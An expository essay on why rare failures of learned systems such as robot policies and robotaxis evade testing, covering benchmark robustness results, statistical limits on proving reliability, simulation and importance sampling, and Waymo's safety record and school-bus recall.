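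Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. The classifiers' accuracy was almost identical on ordinary test images, but it varied more than ten times as widely on pixelated ones. Similarly, networks for grading diabetic eye disease did about equally well on images from camera types in the training data, but some did much worse than others on a camera type missing from it. A company that deploys the network with the best test score may therefore unknowingly pick one that does poorly on unfamiliar kinds of images.

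Such hidden differences can be large in robot policies, the programs that turn camera images into arm movements. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tested several policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and on part of LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same scenes. One policy succeeded in 97.45 per cent of runs on LIBERO and 55.58 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. Another succeeded in 96.75 per cent on LIBERO and 79.95 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. The two policies have different designs, so the gap isn't just luck in training. Still, anyone choosing between them by their LIBERO scores would have picked the one that did much worse on the altered scenes.

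D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for a model's intended use. These tests can distinguish between models that otherwise perform equally well, if engineers know which stresses to apply.

### High confidence far from the data

Failures on unfamiliar inputs are more dangerous when the network assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* that ReLU networks, a common type, tend to do this on inputs far from their training data.

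A ReLU network consists largely of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. As a result, the network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, $\alpha x$ stays in a single region for good, and the score for class $k$ is

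$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + b_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $b_k$ no longer change. Unless two classes tie exactly, the gap $\Delta$ between the highest score and the next therefore keeps growing as $\alpha$ does. With two classes, the network's confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent confidence, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3 per cent. As $\alpha$ increases, confidence approaches 100 per cent, even though the input resembles the training data less and less.

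The proof applies to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Since pixels have a maximum brightness, it doesn't show that any particular photograph will produce a confident mistake. But Hein and colleagues also found high confidence in experiments on real images from datasets the networks had not seen. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise images helped considerably, but it can't remove high confidence very far from the training data, because that follows from the network's form. Engineers have therefore developed separate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

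### Robot arms in altered scenes

Learned robot arms are useful for studying these failures because researchers can change one thing at a time in a simulator. Most of the policies in these tests are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output arm movements. They usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Many score above 95 per cent on the LIBERO test, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO tests models on the same tasks they trained on, with objects shifted too slightly for a person to see the difference.

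*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about these tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. The table gives the success rates of three of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
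| Layout of the objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Noise in the images | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Position of the camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting posture | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

Some of the changes were modest, as Fei and colleagues describe them, but the largest doubled the camera's distance from the scene. Models performed better under new lighting if they also had a camera on the arm's wrist, close to the object. With the main camera blacked out, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of runs.

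The fairly small drop for reworded instructions was a bad sign, because for some tasks the models hardly used the instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, it did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero. The models tended to fetch the original object because they had learned to link the scene directly to a movement.

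Zhou and colleagues found the same behaviour in three models. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle used to be and closed on air. A string of meaningless letters produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction. When they moved objects to new places or changed the task, success fell close to zero in most tests, although the strongest model, π0.5, reached 38 per cent on one group of tasks with moved objects. These scores are lower than the layout scores in LIBERO-Plus, probably because LIBERO-Plus counts added clutter as a change of layout, and many models can ignore clutter.

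Newer models do better. In 2025, none of the models Fei and colleagues tested scored above 70 per cent overall on LIBERO-Plus without extra training on altered scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03 per cent for ABot-M0, compared with 96.75 per cent on the unaltered tasks. The best policy from Yu and colleagues reached 81.14 per cent on a sample of 1,506 variants. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair* (2026) reports 85 per cent for its own system, but only 66 per cent on the longest tasks.

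Progress is uneven, however. The model in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs with a changed starting posture, well ahead of older models. With a changed camera, it succeeded in only 41.5 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent for an older model. Larger changes also still reduce performance more. The system in *Leap-VLA* (2026) scored 80.4 per cent on the easiest level of LIBERO-Plus and 53.3 per cent on the hardest.

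One promising approach is to have the model reason about the task before it moves. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a general model that reasons in text and trained it in simulation by trial and error, without demonstrations. It scored 74.4 per cent on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, well below the 96.9 per cent for π0.5. But on new tasks in familiar scenes it scored 57.4 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent for π0.5 in earlier published results. This is a large improvement on the failure that looked most like memorisation. Both models lost 11 to 12 points on LIBERO-Plus, where most changes affect only what the cameras record, so the approach didn't help there. The new model is also slow, needing about four seconds of reasoning before each move even on very fast hardware.

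Some weaknesses appear only when researchers try new disturbances. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against 22 disturbances, including splashes on the lens, delayed commands and faulty readings of the arm's position. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most on average. A single irrelevant clause in the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and one other model with almost no successes, while the other five kept at least 60 per cent of theirs. Yet OpenVLA-OFT had coped fairly well with the longer, chattier instructions in LIBERO-Plus, so engineers can't assume that a model that tolerates one kind of extra wording will tolerate another.

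Chen and colleagues give all 22 disturbances equal weight, but a particular warehouse might have constant network delays and no splashes, so the overall scores in these tests are not error rates in use. To estimate the error rate there, a buyer would have to put the warehouse's own share of each disturbance into the group formula.

Simulated scenes may also differ from real ones, but small trials on physical robots show a similar pattern. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), dimming the room from about 300 to 27 lux lowered success from 98 to 92 per cent, but with the camera turned by about 13 degrees, only 11 of 50 trials (22 per cent) succeeded. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) likewise reports that such policies are usually more sensitive to camera position and starting positions than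 to lighting and background. Similar-looking objects can also lower success. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 had to handle a cucumber or a flower. Placing a carrot beside the cucumber, or extra flowers beside the flower, cut its average success from 90 to 35 per cent, with ten trials per task.

### Retraining and broader data

The usual response to a failure is to collect examples of it and train again. Cummings doubts that this can keep up, because every new sensor and every new condition may need its own large batch of data. Retraining may also not fix even the failure that prompted it, for several reasons.

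A few hundred new examples are a tiny share of a large dataset, so they may hardly affect the average error that training reduces. Giving them more weight can make performance worse elsewhere. *SkillWeaver* (2026) compares versions of the robot-control model π0.5 trained for the same number of steps with and without extra generated data. On one task, placing a wine bottle on a rack, the extra data raised success from 0 to 44 per cent in one test condition but lowered it from 90 to 38 per cent in another.

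The added examples can also contain a new shortcut. If engineers photograph all their box carriers in one aisle, the network may learn to recognise the aisle instead. Engineers can't read a network the way they read a written rule, so they have to test it again to see whether it learned the shortcut, and the test may share the flaw in the new data. Failures can also persist after a software update in the field. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, kept illegally passing stopped school buses after an update.

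Sometimes more examples don't teach the missing skill. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy scored zero on five tasks when two objects swapped places, and so did a version with further trial-and-error training. In *Awomo-SimDataEngine* (2026), adding simulated data raised success on LIBERO-PRO from 46.7 per cent to between 46.9 and 48.0 per cent, differences small enough to be chance.

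More data can help reduce these failures, and the best evidence comes from LIBERO-Plus itself. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes. Its overall score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent, and its score with a changed camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. With a changed starting posture, though, its score rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent.

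Varied data helped with the camera because it made the old shortcut useless. If the training scenes come from many viewpoints, an object's place in the picture no longer predicts the right arm movement, so a network has to use something else to lower its loss. Augmentation, which means training on altered copies of existing examples, works the same way and takes little effort, since an engineer can blur, crop or darken thousands of pictures automatically. The score of 92.8 per cent may overstate the network's performance, because the same automated process generated both the new training scenes and the test scenes.

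Training on several viewpoints also has mixed results on real robots. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports tests of policies with cameras in positions absent from the training data. On a task with a headphone stand, ordinary training on several views gave 5 successes in 30 trials. A method that also trains the network to choose the same action from every view gave 14. On an easier task with a laptop lid, the same method succeeded in all 30 trials.

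Engineers can also get more out of the data they have. Yu and colleagues trained one policy to imitate the demonstrated movements and also to predict features of what the camera would record 16 steps later. It scored 79.95 per cent on their sample of LIBERO-Plus, while a version that learned only the movements scored 61.35 per cent. Engineers can make this change or broaden the data without first collecting every failure, which is an advantage over repairing cases one by one. But error rates can stay high on groups of cases that nobody thought to vary, and engineers will learn of these only through testing.

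## Why can testing not find the rare cases before deployment?

Testing is good at finding common failures. If a picking robot drops one parcel in a hundred, an engineer who watches it for an afternoon will see several drops. But even a long test may contain no rare failures, so a clean result is weak evidence that they don't exist.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of its trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it completes $n$ trials without failing is $(1-p)^n$. An engineer who has seen $n$ clean trials can work out how large $p$ would have to be for such a record to have only a 5 per cent chance:

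$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on a failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. A robot that completes 3,000 picks without an error probably has an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The same bound applies when a person checks a sample of finished parcels. If all 300 parcels in a sample are good, the error rate could still be 1 per cent.

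Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Koopman calculates that the risk of dying over one mile is about the same as the chance of winning the Powerball grand prize with three tickets. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company would need

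$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate some 200 times the human one.

Even 275 million miles is optimistic. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of being involved in none. A car twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance. A fair test must therefore allow for some deaths, which requires far more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, a company would have to observe $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock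 also calculated that a fleet 20 per cent safer than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of proving that it is safer.

Common harms require much less testing. Police and insurers receive reports of about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a car crashes no more often than that. The same 100 cars could drive that distance in a month. Fatal crashes are too rare for road testing to show, before launch, that a car's fatality rate is low.

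Several people have objected to the numbers. The website Driverless Future pointed out in 2016 that one crash can kill several people, so a driver's failures should be measured in fatal crashes, not deaths. This is fair, but fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, so the required distance rises by about 9 per cent. In a December 2025 mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one engineer asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. But a fleet of that size is already a deployment, and so is Waymo's, which gathers much of its mileage while carrying passengers. If the cars are only as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die over those 8.8 billion miles.

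Koopman objected in the same thread to relying on the total at all. A fleet might match the human death rate and still drive negligently, or shift risk from one group to another, such as from its passengers to pedestrians.

### Why an update weakens old evidence

The rule of three assumes that $p$ stays the same. Developers break this assumption whenever they change the software. Suppose the 100-car fleet gets a new version every month. Each version drives about 1.8 million miles, and judged on those miles alone, its death rate could be as high as 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human figure.

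Miles driven by older versions are still some evidence of a new version's safety if the new version is at least as good, but the company has to establish that it is. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm it might do. They see no way to become confident in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. Retraining a network makes this harder because it can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, as happened with the robot that placed wine bottles.

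The world also changes, so a version's driving record becomes less informative over time even if the software stays the same. Another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread agrees with Koopman that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's mileage would be too small to support its claim even if conditions had not changed, the claim fails regardless of how much they changed.

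### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before robotaxi developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. This requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

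They approached the matter through belief instead of error bounds. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The chance that it will run at least $t$ hours more is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

If $t = t_0$, this is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for a thousand more. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer can do better only by starting with strong confidence in the program. Someone who will test for only a thousand hours, but wants even odds of the program surviving a million, must more or less believe before the test begins that it will last that long.

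NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. The wait is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

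Developers hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating. As they repair a program, failures become less frequent, and a statistical model can project this trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. For one program, the fitted trend implied that each repair cut the failure rate about fourfold, so 23 repairs would make it reliable enough for an aircraft. But developers can repair a bug only after it causes a failure, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

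Redundancy also helps less than people hoped. If two teams write the same program separately, and each version fails on one input in 10,000, both would fail together on only one in 100 million if their failures were independent. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written versions gained much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too. A stop sign on a loose pole, for example, would presumably be hard for both of two independently trained networks.

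Developers can also appeal to their record or to mathematical proof. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a method that has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects has an expected chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding in the next. Ten successes therefore justify about 92 per cent confidence, far less than an aircraft needs. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For road vehicles, it is hard even to state what to prove. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether the car is right to do so depends on who else is in the junction.

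According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Robotaxis have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, roughly 270 times the aircraft figure, so a very large fleet can reach that target within years. But a robotaxi's cameras can record anything that turns up in a street, whereas an aircraft's control software reads a known set of instruments.

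### Why the shape of the tail matters

A company could reply that it doesn't need to prove its car safe in advance, because it can drive the car, find the failures and fix them until few are left. Koopman's heavy-tail objection is that surprises on the road may be too varied for this to work. Whether the objection holds depends on how the surprises are distributed.

In each of two imaginary cities, a car meets a surprise once per 10,000 miles, or about 100 times in a million miles. The first city has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. The second has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A kind that occurs at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile has a chance of $e^{-\lambda m}$ of not appearing in $m$ miles. If engineers permanently fix every kind they see, without breaking anything else, the share of the original surprises that remains is as follows.

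| Miles driven | Left in the first city | Left in the second city |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 10 million | almost none | 90% |
| 100 million | almost none | 37% |
| 1 billion | almost none | 0.005% |

After a million miles, the engineers in the first city have almost nothing left to fix. The engineers in the second city have made about ten times as many repairs, but their car still meets a surprise every 10,100 miles.

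Real streets have both common and rare surprises, so progress is fast at first and then slows. Littlewood and Strigini found this pattern in ordinary software. In tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

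Engineers don't know in advance which city they are in, but their records contain a clue. In the first city, the 100 surprises are the same ten kinds about ten times each. In the second, nearly all of them are different. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes use of this. If $N$ is the number of surprises so far and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, then

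$$P(\text{next surprise is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Suppose kind $k$ occurs at a rate of $\lambda_k$ per mile. Over $m$ miles, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is $\sum_k \lambda_k m\, e^{-\lambda_k m}$. The expected rate per mile at which unseen kinds will then turn up is $\sum_k \lambda_k e^{-\lambda_k m}$, which is the same sum divided by $m$. So if $N_1$ kinds were seen exactly once, $N_1/m$ estimates that rate, and dividing it by the overall rate of surprises, $N/m$, gives the formula $N_1/N$. In the first city the estimate is almost certainly zero. In the second, about 99 of the 100 surprises are one-offs, so the estimate is about 99 per cent.

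This check is easy and useful because it gives an estimate for cases that nobody has seen, but the result depends on what someone decides to count as a kind. If a police officer waving traffic through and a road worker with a sign are both counted as "a person directing traffic", there are fewer one-offs than if they are listed separately, so a company could improve its score by using broader categories. The estimate also covers only surprises that somebody noticed, in conditions like those already driven, and it doesn't distinguish harmless surprises from deadly ones.

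Koopman thinks engineers can also generalise from what they have seen, so that one road worker with a sign prompts them to prepare for flaggers of every sort. A repair that covers a whole class of situations removes many rare kinds at once, which makes the second city more like the first.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from, even when they are in the data. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) argues that rarity obscures the signal that training depends on.

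A network learns in small steps. For each example in a batch, the training program calculates the gradient, the change to the network's parameters that would most improve its result on that example. It then averages these gradients and adjusts the parameters accordingly. Liu and Feng consider a case where only a small share $\rho$ of the examples contain any information about safety. The other examples' gradients cancel out on average, but only imperfectly in any finite batch, so they add noise.

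Let $\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$ be the variance of the gradient when training uses every example, and $\sigma_{\text{rare}}^2$ the variance when it sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. On the assumption that ordinary examples push the network about as hard as critical ones, Liu and Feng prove that

$$\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 \ge \frac{\sigma_{\text{rare}}^2}{\rho}.$$

If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times larger. So if critical events become ten times rarer, the program needs about a hundred times as many examples to get an equally clear signal from the full data, but only ten times as many if it can ignore the ordinary ones.

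Training only on the critical examples would require someone to identify them first, which is a good part of the problem. Crashes alone aren't enough, because a network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Much of a crash recording may also be useless, since nothing dangerous happens until another driver swerves.

Rarity is a problem for systems that learn from averages over examples, so Liu and Feng probably overstate the case when they call it the root cause of the safety problem in driverless cars. A written rule such as "don't drive into anything solid" needs no examples of crashes, although rules have their own weaknesses. People also learn to drive with very few crashes of their own.

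### Making rare events common

Engineers can make rare dangerous events frequent in a simulator and then correct for the added frequency, a method called importance sampling. Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the software crashes on 10 per cent of those trips and on no others. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 trips, so an ordinary simulation needs about 5 million trips to produce 50 crashes. If the engineer makes the other car cut in on every second trip, 1,000 trips produce about 50 crashes. Cut-ins are now 5,000 times too frequent, so each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash. The total is 0.01 crashes in 1,000 trips, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

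More generally, let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of a traffic situation $x$ in the real world and $p_\theta(x)$ its probability in the exaggerated simulation. With $N$ simulated runs, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_0(x_i)}{p_\theta(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ is dangerous}\}.$$

It is hard to know what to exaggerate, so O'Kelly and colleagues had a program search for it. They simulated a stretch of highway with other cars, whose behaviour they had learned from US government traffic recordings, and scored each run by how close, in seconds, the tested car came to a collision. The program ran a batch, picked out the most dangerous runs, shifted the simulation towards similar situations, and repeated. It found dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as ordinary random simulation. Simulations also run faster than real time and on many processors at once,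 so the gain over road driving was 10 to 300 times for each processor.

A factor of 20 helps but is small next to the billions of miles at issue, so most of the benefit comes from cheap computing. The method also gets harder to use as scenes grow more complicated. Liu and Feng point out that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of variables, because a few runs with very large weights dominate the sum. Most tests of this type have therefore used short scenes with few road users.

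Liu and Feng's idea of keeping only the critical moments also applies to testing. An hour of simulated driving may contain a few seconds in which the other drivers' choices matter. A tester that varies only those choices has far fewer variables to handle, but recognising the critical moments is still difficult.

### What the simulator leaves out

Every one of these methods faces the objection that a simulator can produce only what its makers put into it, or at least made possible. For importance sampling, this follows from the formula. If the model gives a situation a probability of zero, its weight $p_0(x)$ is zero, and no amount of exaggeration will bring it into the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues' program searched over the other drivers' behaviour and over starting positions and speeds. It could discover an unusually nasty combination of these, but not a road worker with a stop sign.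 A car's real crash rate is

$$p = p_{\text{modelled}} + p_{\text{unmodelled}},$$

and simulation can make the estimate of the first term as precise as anyone likes without touching the second.

The first term may also be wrong, because it depends on how often the modelled events occur in reality. If sharp cut-ins are twice as common as the engineer assumed, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimate is meaningful only to the extent that the real pattern of traffic can be estimated. But engineers lack data on very rare behaviour.

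The objection applies less to searching for failures than to estimating their rate. An engineer looking for faults to fix doesn't need to know whether a cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000 or one in 20,000, because a plausible simulated crash is worth preventing either way. But a search that finds no failures shows only that the car copes with the situations the program was able to try.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument and noted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubt remained because the test equipment could be faulty, and so could the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the program's answer was right. If the oracle is wrong about the same cases as the program, even a billion simulated miles won't reveal the errors.

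A newer approach builds test scenes from real recordings. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned ordinary dashcam videos of road works in 17 US cities into 4,244 three-dimensional scenes in which a simulated car can drive. It checked each scene by replaying the human driver's path. All the drivers had got through without incident, so if the simulator penalised the path, the reconstruction or the map was probably wrong. The 2,201 scenes that passed became a test for planners, which received the positions of all objects and so did not have to recognise them.

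All the planners scored far below the human path, which scored above 90. Three learned planners scored between 18 and 33, a planner built on written rules scored 53, and a learned planner with a rule-based safety check scored 57.5. A common mistake was to follow the mapped lane when cones and barrels directed traffic out of it. When the researchers stopped penalising planners for leaving the temporary route, the best score rose to 68.8. The rule-based planner's advantage over the three learned planners fits the curse of rarity, since none of the planners had trained on these scenes and a rule against hitting obstacles can work in a work zone without training examples.

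Videos weaken the objection but don't remove it. A camera records arrangements of cones that no simulator designer would think of, but Ghosh and colleagues chose road works because driverless cars were already known to struggle with them. Their check may also discard good scenes. The human path scores only 85 on an established set of difficult scenes, which is below their cut-off and suggests that some of the strangest recordings could fail because they are strange. The edited street images of Luo and colleagues are also limited to the hazards that somebody thought to include in a list of 21 tasks.

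Abrecht and colleagues doubt that anyone can finish such a list. An engineer can describe a junction by its lanes, signs and traffic, but cameras also respond to lighting, texture and colour, and the combinations of these are practically infinite. They recommend recording in many real places and conditions, because these recordings contain details that nobody thought to specify and that test tracks and synthetic images tend to lack.

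Driving on real roads is therefore still the only way to sample cases that engineers have not modelled, but it is slow. It works best combined with simulation. Engineers can use a simulator to test a car thousands of times on each kind of trouble they know about, and can use the events that appear only once in the road records to estimate how often unknown kinds still occur.

The car industry's rules already provide for finding some rare cases after launch. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, the standard ISO 21448 calls for manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and then to keep monitoring their cars in use in case the estimate was wrong or the world has changed. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in, and pilot studies on public roads in which developers, insurers, government and consumers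 share the liability.

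## What have robotaxis shown about rare cases on public roads?

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest driverless record in the United States, and by most measures a good one. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the areas around San Francisco and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. But since 2025, its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

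### The average record

Waymo's cars were in about 3 serious-injury crashes, and the percentages imply that average drivers would have been in about 58. For injury crashes of any kind, the figures are about 180 for Waymo and 1,020 for average drivers.

Waymo's researchers calculate crash rates for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that the comparison covers, which excludes freeways, and divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven. Some districts are more dangerous than others, so they give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate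 to allow for this. The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that it must file with NHTSA, which include minor scrapes.

These choices change the size of the gap between Waymo and human drivers but don't eliminate it. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. The gap varies more by city. Waymo's injury rates are similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco and 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles.

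The average human driver may also be too low a standard. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking, and it doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo says the mileage data needed to separate these groups mostly don't exist. In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo avoided part of this problem by using insurance claims. They found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models.

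Waymo's researchers wrote the papers behind the benchmark, but independent reviewers checked them for scientific journals, and the company publishes its list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculations. David Zuby, chief research officer at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has praised this openness, though his praise is not an endorsement of the result. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* draws on federal data to report that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

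The advantage on injuries is therefore probably real and large. The record can't yet settle the question of deaths, because 271 million miles is only about as far as Kalra and Paddock said a fleet would have to drive without a death. The record also covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about how the cars perform on freeways.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports as the prompt in its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

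Waymo gave its explanation in the recall form it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as being in the way and drive on to clear the path. The engineers had instructed the car both to stop for a school bus's red lights and to stay out of the bus's way. Both instructions are usually sensible, but the new release changed which one took priority.

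Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars. It filed the recall on 10 December. (A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its repair, and the cars stay on the road.)

Waymo's explanation may not cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents since May, three months before the release that Waymo blames. In Austin, the school district documented 19 incidents. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, and says Waymo refused.

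By January 2026, Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, at least four of them after the update meant to prevent them, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. One of the January cases had a different cause. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant about the bus, and the assistant gave the wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The problem therefore persisted, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the cars drove much more in the nearly twelve months after it. Waymo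 replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

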